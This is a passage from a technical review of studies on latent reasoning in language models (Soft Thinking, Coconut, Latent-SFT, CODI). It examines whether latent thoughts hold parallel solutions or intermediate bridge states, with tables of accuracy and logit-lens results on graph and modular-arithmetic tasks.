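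Wu and colleagues therefore built more balanced mixtures. They chose steps where the two leading tokens led to clearly different predictions and weighted them 60% and 40%. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the ten highest-scoring tokens for the mixture with the top five for each token alone. Over the first two or three layers, the mixture's list overlapped increasingly with both. After that, its overlap with the first token's list rose to 100% while its overlap with the second's declined. The model seems to start on both continuations and then drop one within a single pass, even though the second token supplied 40% of the input. The result is correlational, however, and a candidate that falls out of the top ten may still be partly encoded in the vector.

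If the model follows only the heaviest token in each mixture, Soft Thinking should resemble greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely token. Wu and colleagues found that the text formed by the heaviest tokens was closer to greedy output than ordinary sampled text was. The accuracy results fit this prediction less well. The table gives average percentage accuracy on eight maths, science and programming benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because three of the published averages do not match them.

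| Model | Greedy text | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.8 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

Soft Thinking matches greedy decoding in the first model, but is more than two points worse in the second and more than two points better in the third. The last column shows a variant that adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities before turning them back into weights, so that a different token can dominate each time. This variant is one to two points more accurate than ordinary sampling. A model that follows only the dominant token would also benefit from the noise, since that token would vary. The small advantage over sampling may mean that the lower-weighted tokens carry some useful information, but it doesn't show that the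 model pursues several solutions.

### Coconut after pretraining

Coconut gives a pretrained model a chance to learn how to use vector inputs. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three models from the SmolLM2 family on ProsQA, then removed the latent thoughts. To score the answers without thoughts, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two categories named in the question and counted the higher one as its choice. These are the percentages of correct answers:

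| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss is 1.0 point, or three of the 300 validation problems. An earlier version of the study, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, reported 96.6% accuracy without latent thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues separately analyzed 500 test problems and found 17 that GPT-2 solved only with latent thoughts. On those problems the right category never dominated the lens readings, so the thoughts may help in the few cases where the model has not reached an answer while reading the question.

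They also used the lens to track the model's preference among the nouns in each problem. In Tom's problem, the correct path runs through terpus and brimpus to lempus, so at the first step terpus is the correct next entity, dumpus is the wrong neighbour and lempus is the target. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, the correct next entity had the largest share early on, and the target had the largest share at the final step. In the Coconut model, the target dominated from step 0 and its share did not build up over the steps. This pattern underlies the shortcut that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report, in which the thoughts merely copy a finished answer.

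The copying looks different on ProntoQA, where the Coconut model gave the correct answer about 93% of the combined probability of "True" and "False" before the first thought. This share fell to about 60% during the thoughts and recovered afterwards. The recovery need not have come through the thoughts, because the model can still attend directly to the question when it answers. The shortcut may therefore bypass the latent thoughts on ProntoQA, whereas the answer at least appears in the thoughts on ProsQA.

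### Coconut from random weights

In the third setting, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the problems with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. On four-step problems, the correct next entity usually had the highest probability at intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. The pattern was similar when the model learned to write its steps before switching to latent thoughts, though the correct entity had slightly more weight.

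13.8% is far below the 50% a model would get by guessing between two categories, so unless the model systematically prefers the wrong category, it must be able to answer with any of its 40 symbols. Results for very narrow models support this, since a two-layer model with eight dimensions solved only 40.8% of the problems even with its thoughts. In the reachability construction, an answer marker placed directly after the root would give equal weight to the root and both candidates, so picking one of the three at random would be right a third of the time.

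Part of the fall from 94.5% to 13.8% may therefore come from answers that name neither category. The result still shows that the two-layer model needs its thoughts to answer correctly, but the 80.7-point loss is not directly comparable with the loss of at most 1.0 point in the fine-tuned models, where the scoring allowed only two answers. The 13.8% is also low compared with three further training runs, in which two-layer models averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without.

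The lens readings from these models clearly meet the weak definition of superposition, but they do not establish whether the model searches in parallel. After two steps in Tom's problem, the wrong neighbours are fompus, gerpus and lorpus, which all follow from terpus, as the correct next entity does. A breadth-first search would then continue from fompus to yerpus. Because yerpus does not follow from brimpus, the entity on the correct path, the analysis would count it under "other", together with nouns that Tom's facts do not lead to. The categories can therefore show uncertainty about the next step at each junction of the correct path, but not whether the model follows the wrong branches any further.

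### Pretraining and commitment to one token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse in pretrained models to next-token prediction. A model's pretraining loss is lower when it puts high probability on the token that comes next, so its last layers learn to commit to one token. Coconut feeds the last layer's output back into the model, so this commitment could remove the alternatives before the next step can use them.

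To test this, they mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and fed the mixtures to Qwen2-1.5B. The entropy of the lens distribution fell sharply in the final layers, however many tokens they mixed. It stayed high in every layer of a copy of the model with random weights. The last-layer drop remained after they fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut, but was much smaller in models trained from scratch.

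The comparison with random weights shows that pretraining makes the output confident, as it is meant to. A network with random weights hasn't learned to prefer any token, so its entropy should be high for both a single token and a mixture. Low entropy also doesn't prove that the alternatives are gone from the vector. If one candidate scores 20 and another 10, the softmax gives the second only about 0.005% of the probability, even though its score is half that of the first. A later step could in principle read that score from the vector. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the weaker candidate in the vector and check whether later steps respond.

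The two-layer model that first learned to write its steps trained on next-token prediction before switching to latent thoughts, yet its thoughts still spread probability over several neighbours. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore accept that next-token training cannot be the only reason GPT-2 lacks clear signs of superposition. Long training on ordinary text may have a stronger effect than short training on graph problems. Depth is another possible cause, since GPT-2 has 12 layers rather than two.

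### Width, depth and reliance on the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that for models trained from scratch, success depends on embedding width rather than the number of layers. They trained two- and four-layer models at eight widths and tested each with and without latent thoughts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Width | 2 layers, with thoughts | 2 layers, without | 4 layers, with thoughts | 4 layers, without |
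|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| 32 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| 64 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 | 90.5 | 32.7 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 | 96.2 | 16.0 |

Accuracy with thoughts generally rises with width, and the four-layer model is never better than the two-layer model of the same width. Wider models also have more parameters, but size alone does not explain the gain. A four-layer model of width 256 solves 66.6% of the problems and a two-layer model of width 384 solves 91.6%, although their layers have similar numbers of parameters, about 3.1 million and 3.5 million. These estimates use the approximate formula for a standard GPT-2-style transformer, 12 × layers × width².

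The models begin to depend strongly on their thoughts at a width of 256 with two layers and 384 with four. These widths are far above the theoretical minimum, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues put at roughly one dimension per node, or about 28 dimensions for these graphs. Models with 32 to 128 dimensions should therefore have room for the nodes, but they do not learn to use it and gain at most 6.5 points from their thoughts.

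The width a model needs may depend partly on its training settings. The two-layer model of width 384 in *Emergence of Superposition* scored far below the 91.6% here, and the 12-layer model in that study did well only after its training settings were changed. A low score can therefore result from poor training rather than a lack of capacity.

Depth has little effect on accuracy in the width experiments, but those include only two- and four-layer models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained models with 8 and 12 layers at a width of 768. The next table shows one run at each depth, followed by the average of three further runs.

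| Layers | Single run, with / without thoughts | Three runs, with / without thoughts | Average loss in the three runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 / 13.8 | 96.0 / 30.9 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 96.2 / 16.0 | 96.9 / 33.2 | 63.7 |
| 8 | 95.2 / 53.0 | 83.4 / 67.9 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 71.7 / 54.4 | 17.3 |

On average, the deeper models lose far less accuracy without their thoughts, which contradicts the idea that depth does not matter. The loss is fairly consistent across the 8-layer runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. For 12 layers, the standard deviation is 26.8 points, more than the average loss, so at least one of the three runs must have lost about two points or less. The 4-layer models also vary widely, and one still solved 61.8% of the problems without thoughts.

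The lens readings of the single runs fit this pattern. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the target appeared by the second reasoning step, with no clear progression from one entity to the next. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the extra layers let a model extract the answer directly from the question. But the deep models trained from scratch do not fully reproduce GPT-2's shortcut. Fine-tuned GPT-2 solves 99.0% of its problems without thoughts, while the 12-layer models average only 54.4%. Some may have learned a partial shortcut, while others trained poorly.

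The evidence suggests that width helps a model learn the search, while additional layers make the model less likely to rely on latent thoughts to carry it out. Width does not explain the difference between the fine-tuned and from-scratch models, because GPT-2 also has 768 dimensions. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of depth, researchers would need to compare pretrained and randomly initialised models with the same number of layers, vocabulary and scoring.

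### Latent-SFT and the count of parallel paths

These negative results are for pretrained models, but *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can produce a superposition of several solutions. Its method, Latent-SFT, uses mixtures of token embeddings as Soft Thinking does, but trains the model to produce and read them. An encoder first compresses every two or four tokens of a written solution into one mixture, and a decoder must be able to recover the rest of the solution from it. The language model then learns to generate these mixtures by itself.

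With mixtures that each replace two tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model solved 52.4% of the GSM8K-Aug test problems in 12.8 latent steps on average. The same model trained to write its reasoning solved 49.4% with 70.1 tokens. Deng and colleagues also report large gains over earlier latent methods, but this comparison is less reliable because their reproduction of CODI reached only 13.3%, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe obtained 56.0% with CODI and a Llama model of the same size. The comparison with written reasoning shows that trained mixtures can be efficient, but Deng and colleagues need a further measurement to claim superposition.

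For that, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative correct solutions to the GSM8K-Aug test problems, and removed those that were too similar in wording. They divided each solution into short pieces and matched each piece with a latent step. For solution m and latent step t, the mass is the total probability that step t gives to the tokens in the matching piece, counting only the 100 most likely tokens. The remaining calculation is:

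scoreₘ = average over t of log(massₘ,ₜ + ε)

Pₘ = exp(scoreₘ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

N_eff = exp(−Σₘ Pₘ log Pₘ)

The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Pₘ is the share of support for solution m. N_eff, the effective number of paths, equals 1 when one solution has all the support and 4 when four solutions share it equally.

Different solutions often begin the same way, so Deng and colleagues do not treat every value above 1 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They set the threshold at 1.7, which they say corresponds to about 70% support for one path and 30% for another. By their formula, that split gives 1.84, and a value of 1.7 corresponds to a split of roughly 78% to 22%. The discrepancy makes little difference because their models average between three and four paths, and most problems have values above both 1.7 and 1.84.

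A more serious problem is that correct solutions to the same arithmetic problem use many of the same tokens throughout. In one example, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. One accepted alternative is 3 + 4 = 7, then (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. Both contain the numbers 16, 3, 4, 2 and 18, and both subtract and multiply. A latent step that compresses part of the first solution can therefore give probability to tokens from the second, even if the model never computed 3 + 4.

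The training makes this overlap more likely because it packs several tokens from one solution into each mixture. Deng and colleagues confirm with a separate measure that each latent step covers, on average, more than one token from the reference solution. They also find that the effective number of paths rises with the compression ratio. That rise could come from parallel reasoning or from longer pieces that share more tokens with the alternatives.

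Averaging in the score also makes the support look more even. Suppose two solutions each match ten latent steps, and every step gives the first solution twice as much mass as the second. The average keeps the ratio at 2 to 1, which yields an N_eff of 1.89, above the threshold. Multiplying the ratios, as if the ten steps were independent evidence, would put the first solution ahead by 1,024 to 1. The steps are not fully independent, so that figure would overstate the lead, but the average doesn't reflect that the same solution leads at every step.

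The fixed threshold of 1.7 does not show what N_eff a model following a single path would produce. As a control, researchers could compute N_eff for mixtures built from one known solution, or compare the real alternatives with unrelated calculations that use the same numbers. If N_eff also reached three or four in these controls, it would mainly reflect shared tokens. A stronger test would be to find intermediate results that occur in only one solution, such as 7 in the egg problem, and check whether changing their representation affects later steps.

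## When steps are compressed: arithmetic and state-tracking tasks with known intermediate values

A word problem can often be solved in several ways, so an experimenter can't be sure which intermediate results to look for inside a model. Liang and Pan avoided this difficulty by training CODI on a task whose rule fixes every intermediate value. They found that CODI usually forms all of these values, called bridge states, when a problem has two or three hops. On longer problems, only the last one or two appear in its latent thoughts.

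### The task and the model

Each of Liang and Pan's problems is a list of numbers from 1 to 49. The starting state s₁ is the first number, and each later state is the remainder when sₜ₋₁·xₜ + 1 is divided by 50, where xₜ is the t-th number in the list. For the list 6, 9, 4, s₁ is 6. Next, 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the bridge state s₂ is 5. The answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. A problem with n hops has n + 1 numbers, its bridge states are s₂ to sₙ, and its answer is sₙ₊₁.

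The rule comes from *Iteration Head*, a study of written reasoning. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to write out every state as a remainder after division by 11. They chose a rule in which the order of the numbers matters, because this leaves fewer ways to solve the task. The transformers learned a circuit called an iteration head. Its first layer locates the end of the question, so the second layer can find and copy the next number in the list. The feed-forward part of the second layer then combines this number with the state the model has just written. In CODI, the latent thoughts have to supply that state instead.

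Liang and Pan's default model has three layers with two attention heads each, 256 dimensions, and six latent thoughts between a start marker and an end marker. When it acts as the teacher, it writes out every state. To train a model for n hops, Liang and Pan used lists of every length up to n + 1, with 2,500 examples of each length.

Liang and Pan studied the trained model with the logit lens, linear probes, attention analysis and activation patching. The probes had to identify one of 50 values, so chance accuracy was 2%. For patching, they corrupted a problem by doubling one of its numbers (again keeping the remainder) and measured how much of the lost accuracy patching restored. They restricted both probing and patching to problems the model had solved.

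### Two hops: two routes to the answer

In two-hop problems, both the lens and the probes recover s₂ throughout the six latent thoughts. The last number, x₃, is mostly absent from the thoughts. A probe finds it with almost perfect accuracy at the end marker and about 85% accuracy at the answer position, where several attention heads also attend strongly to x₃ in the question. For the list 6, 9, 4, the thoughts therefore carry the 5, the 4 comes directly from the question, and the answer position combines them into 21, a step Liang and Pan call late fusion.

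Patching supports this description. Doubling the 9 changes s₂ from 5 to 9 and the answer from 21 to 37. Accuracy recovers most when the clean vector replaces the corrupted one at the first or second thought. If the 4 is doubled instead, patching the thoughts has almost no effect, while patching the answer position restores much of the accuracy. The recovery at the answer position is weak evidence by itself, since the model produces its output there. The informative result is that patching the thoughts can repair an error in x₂ but not in x₃.

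Liang and Pan traced how s₂ reaches the answer by stopping the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the two markers around them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. The answer position could still attend to every number in the question, so it evidently cannot recompute s₂ from them. By contrast, fine-tuned GPT-2 barely needed its latent thoughts on ProsQA.

Liang and Pan then left one of the eight positions open at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

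| Start marker | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 | Thought 5 | Thought 6 | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 87 | 97 | 94 | 80 | 47 | 28 | 4 |

Any one of the first four thoughts is enough for the model to solve most problems, so the information it needs is available at several positions.

Liang and Pan also tested whether the thoughts determine the model's answer. They paired problems with the same last number but different bridge states, such as 6, 9, 4 and 6, 10, 4. In the second problem, s₂ is 11 and the answer is 45. They then copied a vector from the second problem into a run on the first. If the vector carries the bridge state, the model should now answer 45.

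Swapping the vector at the start marker with the one from another problem changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the other problem's answer in 90.1%. At the first thought the figures were 97.5% and 80.1%, and at the second they were 91.0% and 71.5%. The swap produced the other problem's answer in 0.5% of cases at the fifth thought and in none at the sixth.

The lens and the probes still find s₂ in the fifth and sixth thoughts. The model can use these thoughts, since it solves 47% or 28% of the problems when it has only one of them to rely on. Normally, though, it can read s₂ from the earlier thoughts, so changing a late copy makes no difference. A probe applied only to the sixth thought would give the correct value but a misleading impression of that thought's role.

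The answer position gets almost nothing directly from the start marker, yet swapping the vector at the marker changes nearly every answer. The information must therefore pass from the marker into the thoughts. This suggests that the model has already done much of the work of computing s₂ by the time it finishes reading the question, and that the thoughts mainly store the result. The swap doesn't prove this, because a vector that held x₁ and x₂ separately could have the same effect.

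### From three hops to thirty-one

With three hops, the model needs two bridge states. With the lens, s₂ is readable early in the latent thoughts, but s₃ is easiest to read at the end marker. Patching shows the same order. If x₁ or x₂ is wrong, patching clean vectors into the first few thoughts restores much of the accuracy. An error in x₃ is best repaired at the end marker, and an error in x₄ at the answer position.

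The model thus works through the problem in order, but it does not use a separate latent thought for each step. The thoughts hold one bridge state, the second bridge state appears at the marker after the thoughts, and the model performs the last update at the answer position. Liang and Pan found this pattern with most of the random seeds and small architectures they tried, but in some runs only s₃ appeared in the thoughts and there was no clear trace of s₂.

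In problems with four or more hops, the early bridge states disappear from the lens readings. Often only the last state, sₙ, remains. In other cases, sₙ₋₁ appears in the early thoughts and sₙ in the later ones, as with s₄ and s₅ in a five-hop problem or s₆ and s₇ in a seven-hop problem. The last number still goes directly to the answer position. Liang and Pan call this a late bottleneck and observed it in problems of up to 31 hops.

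Liang and Pan trained 31-hop models with 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 20 thoughts to test whether the pattern arises because six thoughts are too few to hold 30 bridge states one at a time. Longer sequences of thoughts did not reliably bring back earlier bridge states. Models with two to seven layers and two to eight heads behaved in much the same way.

The model may still compute some of the early values outside its latent thoughts. Liang and Pan also trained a three-layer transformer to give the answer without any latent thoughts or written steps. On five-hop problems, each state sᵢ became readable at the position of the next number in the question. In a five-layer version of the same model, the states were barely readable there. A model can therefore form a chain of states while it reads the question, but whether it does depends on details of the architecture.

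The late bottleneck depends on the divisor, or modulus. Changing the added constant from 1 to 3 or 4 made no qualitative difference, nor did most changes to the modulus. But when Liang and Pan chose a prime modulus such as 41, even sₙ disappeared from the thoughts, and accuracy fell sharply.

### Updates that erase the past

Liang and Pan explain the effect of the modulus by how much information each update preserves. Let m be the modulus and d the greatest common divisor of x and m. Two states s and s′ have the same remainder after multiplication by x when (s − s′)·x is divisible by m. Since x/d and m/d have no common factor, this happens exactly when s − s′ is divisible by m/d. Exactly d states therefore merge into each of the m/d possible results. Adding 1 afterwards shifts the results without merging any more of them.

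If x = 10 and m = 50, then d = 10, and the 50 possible states map to only five: 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. Every state that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5, such as 3, 8 or 13, maps to 31. If the next multiplier, 10, is already available to a model, it needs only the current state's remainder after division by 5 to compute the next state.

If x and m have no common factor, d is 1 and the update is reversible, so every state leads to a different result. With a modulus of 50, this is true for 20 of the 49 possible multipliers (41%). With a modulus of 41, it is true for all 40 because 41 is prime.

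Let u be the share of reversible multipliers. A problem ends with at least k reversible updates in a row with probability uᵏ. In a long problem, the expected length of this final run is

u + u² + u³ + … = u / (1 − u).

For m = 50 this is 20/29, or about 0.7 updates, while for m = 41 the run is the entire sequence. Liang and Pan conclude that with a modulus like 50, a coarse summary of the early steps and the last few updates usually determine the answer, so CODI can do well by concentrating on late values. With a prime modulus like 41, no update erases earlier information, so the model has to carry the whole history forward.

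A run of 0.7 updates understates how much of the history matters. Of the 29 multipliers that merge states when m = 50, 20 share only the factor 2 with it and leave 25 states distinct. An earlier state stops affecting the result only when the product of the later multipliers is divisible by 50. Multiplying by 10 and then by 5 is enough, because 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which leaves 6 for any s. With randomly chosen multipliers, this takes 10.4 updates on average. The answer to a 31-hop problem therefore typically depends on about the last ten multipliers, which the model has to combine somehow to obtain sₙ.

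The same calculation lets us check the explanation against the accuracy Liang and Pan measured for ten moduli. In the table, "updates to erase" is the average number of updates after which earlier history can no longer affect the answer. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers over lists of all lengths up to 32 numbers. Each model has three layers.

| Modulus | Reversible multipliers (%) | Updates to erase | Immediate answer | CODI | Written steps |
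|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 45 | 55 | 7.8 | 39.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| 42 | 29 | 9.1 | 35.7 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| 50 | 41 | 10.4 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| 44 | 47 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 34.2 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 88 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 46 | 49 | 45.1 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
| 41 | 100 | never | 5.4 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
| 43 | 100 | never | 5.3 | 8.6 | 28.7 |
| 47 | 100 | never | 2.1 | 8.3 | 90.9 |

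The share of reversible multipliers predicts CODI's accuracy poorly. Modulus 45 has a larger share than 42, 44, 46 or 50, yet CODI is more accurate on it than on the other four. The time needed to erase information about earlier states correctly ranks all seven composite moduli by accuracy and places the primes last. Modulus 46 shows why the two measures differ. Many multipliers merge pairs of states, but only a multiple of 23 can erase the remaining differences, and 23 is the only such multiplier available. There is only one accuracy figure for each of a handful of moduli, but the results support the idea that forgetting makes the task easier.

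However, the same order holds for the model that answers immediately. Compressibility therefore predicts how hard the task is for a small transformer that cannot write its steps, with or without latent thoughts, and doesn't explain anything specific to latent reasoning. CODI scores higher at every modulus, but it also learns from written chains during training, so the gap can't be attributed to the latent thoughts alone.

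### The same pattern without modular arithmetic

Liang and Pan designed a second task, finite-state function composition, to test whether the pattern depends on modular arithmetic. The task has 50 states and eight functions, each a lookup table that assigns a next state to every state. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of functions, which the model must apply in order. The eight functions stay the same throughout training and testing, so the model can learn their tables.

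Some of the functions are reversible. The others compress the state space to between 1 and 49 possible outputs. After a function with 12 possible outputs, for example, no later function can raise the number of distinct states above 12. Liang and Pan varied the intended share of reversible functions from 0 to 100% and tested problems of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 hops.

On short problems, CODI again formed the bridge states, even when every function was reversible. In two-hop problems, patching the latent thoughts could largely repair the error caused by corrupting the first function. For an error in the last function, patching at the answer position worked best. The two routes seen in the polynomial task therefore also appear when the update is an arbitrary table.

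With five hops, the result depended on the share of reversible functions in the library. When all eight functions compressed the states, the model kept its step-by-step pattern. With intended reversible shares of 20%, 60% and 80%, only late bridge states remained, and with a fully reversible library, none of the expected chain remained. With seven or nine hops, only the last bridge state was readable in the compressive settings, and none was readable in the fully reversible one.

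This replication rules out explanations that depend on peculiarities of remainders or prime numbers. It also shows that compression does not begin at a fixed number of hops. Liang and Pan describe the change as a balance between task difficulty and the model's capacity and training, but they have no formula that predicts where it will occur. Chance could also have affected the results because the function libraries are small, and a function that maps all 50 states to one or two outputs erases nearly all information about the state it receives in every problem that includes it.

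### Does the prime modulus defeat reasoning or learning?

With a modulus of 41, CODI fails to show a reliable bridge state even in two-hop problems. Compressibility does not explain this well, because two hops leave hardly any history to compress and CODI handled up to four reversible updates in the second task. The difference suggests that the model had trouble learning multiplication modulo 41 from the examples it received.

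The accuracy figures are consistent with this. If lists of every length from 1 to 32 count equally, a model that solves only lists of one or two numbers and guesses on the rest would score 2/32 + (30/32) × (1/41), or 8.5%. CODI scored 8.7%. For moduli of 43 and 47, the same calculation gives 8.4% and 8.2%, compared with measured scores of 8.6% and 8.3%. CODI thus seems to have learned little more than how to copy a single number and perform one update.

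Liang and Pan write that CODI largely fails to learn under prime moduli, so the missing bridge state is little evidence of how latent reasoning copes with information that cannot be compressed. A model that never learned the task would lack a bridge state whatever its strategy. The prime failure is consistent with their theory, but a better test would use a reversible task on which the model is accurate and then lengthen the problems gradually. The second task comes closer to this, because the fully reversible library does produce bridge states at two, three and four hops.

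The task can be learned with a prime modulus. The model that writes its steps reached 100% with 41 and 90.9% with 47, but only 28.7% with 43, which shows that training this model can fail too. Cabannes and colleagues' transformers also learned to write the states for a modulus of 11. Their task is a weaker comparison because it allows 0 as an input. Multiplying by 0 resets the state to 1 whatever came before, and this happens about once in eleven updates. Liang and Pan's lists start at 1, so this reset never occurs with a prime modulus.

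Reversible updates also don't require a model to calculate one state after another. Multiplying by x₂ and adding 1, then multiplying by x₃ and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by x₂x₃ and adding x₃ + 1. A model can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Thirty-one updates need only five such rounds, even with a prime modulus. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves more generally that, for any finite-state update rule, some transformer can simulate T updates with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of T. The theorem doesn't cover whether training finds the required weights.

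Models sometimes do learn a parallel solution. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examines language models trained to track permutations of five objects, where every update is reversible. Some models learned to combine groups of updates in parallel across their layers. Others computed the permutation's parity, a simple property, in the early layers and worked out the rest in the same parallel way.

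Parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is an even simpler case. Each 1 flips the state and each 0 leaves it alone, so every update is reversible. Since the order doesn't matter, a transformer can add up all the bits at once. Cabannes and colleagues found that with 32 dimensions, answering immediately worked better than writing out the states for strings of up to 32 bits. Reversibility alone therefore cannot explain why a model fails on long sequences. Performance also depends on how easily the model can combine the updates and whether its training leads it to do so.

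### The influence of the teacher

CODI's training may be partly responsible for the late bottleneck. Liang and Pan tested this on 31-hop problems with a modulus of 50. When they removed the loss that aligns student and teacher at the answer position, the late bridge states and the direct route from the last number remained. When they also removed the teacher's own training loss, so that the model learned only from final answers, the latent thoughts no longer reliably contained the late states.

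Shen and colleagues found that removing the alignment loss sharply reduced a pretrained GPT-2's accuracy on word problems. This seems to conflict with Liang and Pan's result, which concerns whether an internal pattern survived in a much smaller model. But the alignment loss may improve the answers without producing the pattern. Teacher and student share the same weights, so training the teacher to write out the states also affects how the student processes them.

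Liang and Pan suggest that the teacher's full chain pushes the student to compress the calculation. A more specific explanation, which their experiments do not test, may be the format of that chain. The teacher writes sₙ immediately before the answer, so to produce the answer it only has to combine this value with xₙ₊₁ from the question, as an iteration head does. The student inherits whatever circuit the teacher develops for this, so it needs only sₙ from the latent thoughts. The two routes and the late bottleneck could then arise whether or not the updates erase information.

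Changing what the teacher writes, either by leaving out the last bridge state or by reordering the states, could distinguish the two explanations. If the format explanation is right, different values would then appear in the thoughts. If the compressibility explanation is right, late values would still dominate because they still determine the answer.

### Errors and the reach of the account

Failures on long calculations may instead come from small errors building up. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* argues that the uncertainty that helps latent reasoning explore also lets errors accumulate when a task requires exact steps. Many-to-one updates would also help in this case, because they can remove errors. If a model's state is 8 when it should be 3, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 modulo 50 gives 31 either way. With a prime modulus, a correct update can never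 turn a wrong state into the right one.

Both accounts therefore predict that composite moduli should be easier than primes, so the accuracy figures do not distinguish between them, but the bridge states might. If errors accumulate, the latent thoughts should contain early states that become less accurate with each step, whereas if the model compresses the calculation, many early states should never appear. Liang and Pan's readings of long composite problems fit compression better, though the lens may have missed some states.

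Results from CODI may not carry over to latent methods with other training signals. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tests a recurrent method whose intermediate states are directly supervised. On two state-tracking tasks, parity and a task with several interacting integer variables, it generalised to longer sequences better than a model that writes its steps. Every update in the parity task is reversible, so latent reasoning can work on at least one task with reversible updates. But parity has only two states and is much simpler than multiplication modulo 41.

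Liang and Pan draw their conclusions from CODI models with at most seven layers, trained on synthetic problems. Their second task can represent any deterministic process with a finite number of states and operations, since any such process can be written as a library of lookup tables. But a model trained on ordinary text might not handle these processes in the same way. Liang and Pan suggest that language might allow similar compression, because later words often make the details of earlier ones irrelevant, but they leave testing this to future work.

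Most steps in school arithmetic problems are reversible. In the problem about the 600 employees, the last step subtracts 240 from 600 to get 360, and anyone who knows the 600 and the 360 can recover the 240. The account therefore gives no reason to expect early results to drop out because later steps erase them. The problems are also short, and CODI kept its bridge states in short problems even when every update was reversible. Shen and colleagues could also decode many of the intermediate results in word problems from CODI's thoughts. If the account applies to school arithmetic, CODI should start to lose intermediate results only in problems much longer than those in GSM8K-Aug.

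## What can be read from latent thoughts

The first attempts to decode latent thoughts on logic and word problems relied heavily on single examples. Later studies looked for whole solutions in the latent thoughts from more than a thousand problems and tested whether the decoded numbers change when the question changes.

### Coconut's search tree

Hao and colleagues inferred parallel search from the text Coconut generates after one or two latent thoughts. They inserted the end-of-latent marker early in a GPT-2 model trained on ProsQA and let the model continue in text. They recorded the probability it assigned to each noun as the next step, multiplying the token probabilities for nouns with several tokens.

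In an example from Hao and colleagues, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, the model gave its highest probability, 33%, to lempus. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to rorpus, which follows from grimpus. Because the model had not simply continued from lempus, they concluded that the thoughts kept several branches open, as in a breadth-first search.

The search tree comes from this one problem. For the full test set of 500 problems, they plotted the combined probability of the top one, two and three candidates. The curves were well separated after the first thought and closer together after the second. They interpret this as a move from broad exploration to a more focused search. By Cui and colleagues' criterion, this narrowing is evidence against a true breadth-first search, so the curves are better evidence of uncertainty about the next step than of a search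 that develops every branch.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that Coconut's training includes problems in which text follows a few latent thoughts, so its ability to switch to text after them is unsurprising. They also argue that the leading candidate in the test-set curves is the model's final answer, which would mean the model has stopped exploring. This second argument doesn't fit the Alex example, where the leading candidate after one thought was a neighbour on a branch the model then left.

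The two methods of reading may explain the disagreement. The logit lens decodes the thought directly, and in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 it favoured the target from the start. The other method reads the text after a thought, which has to name the next entity on the path because training rewarded that. A model could therefore encode the answer without clearly encoding which neighbour leads to it.

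For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues show one example of a decoded thought. Its top tokens were intermediate results, and they write that the first thought often decodes to such results.

### Intermediate results in CODI

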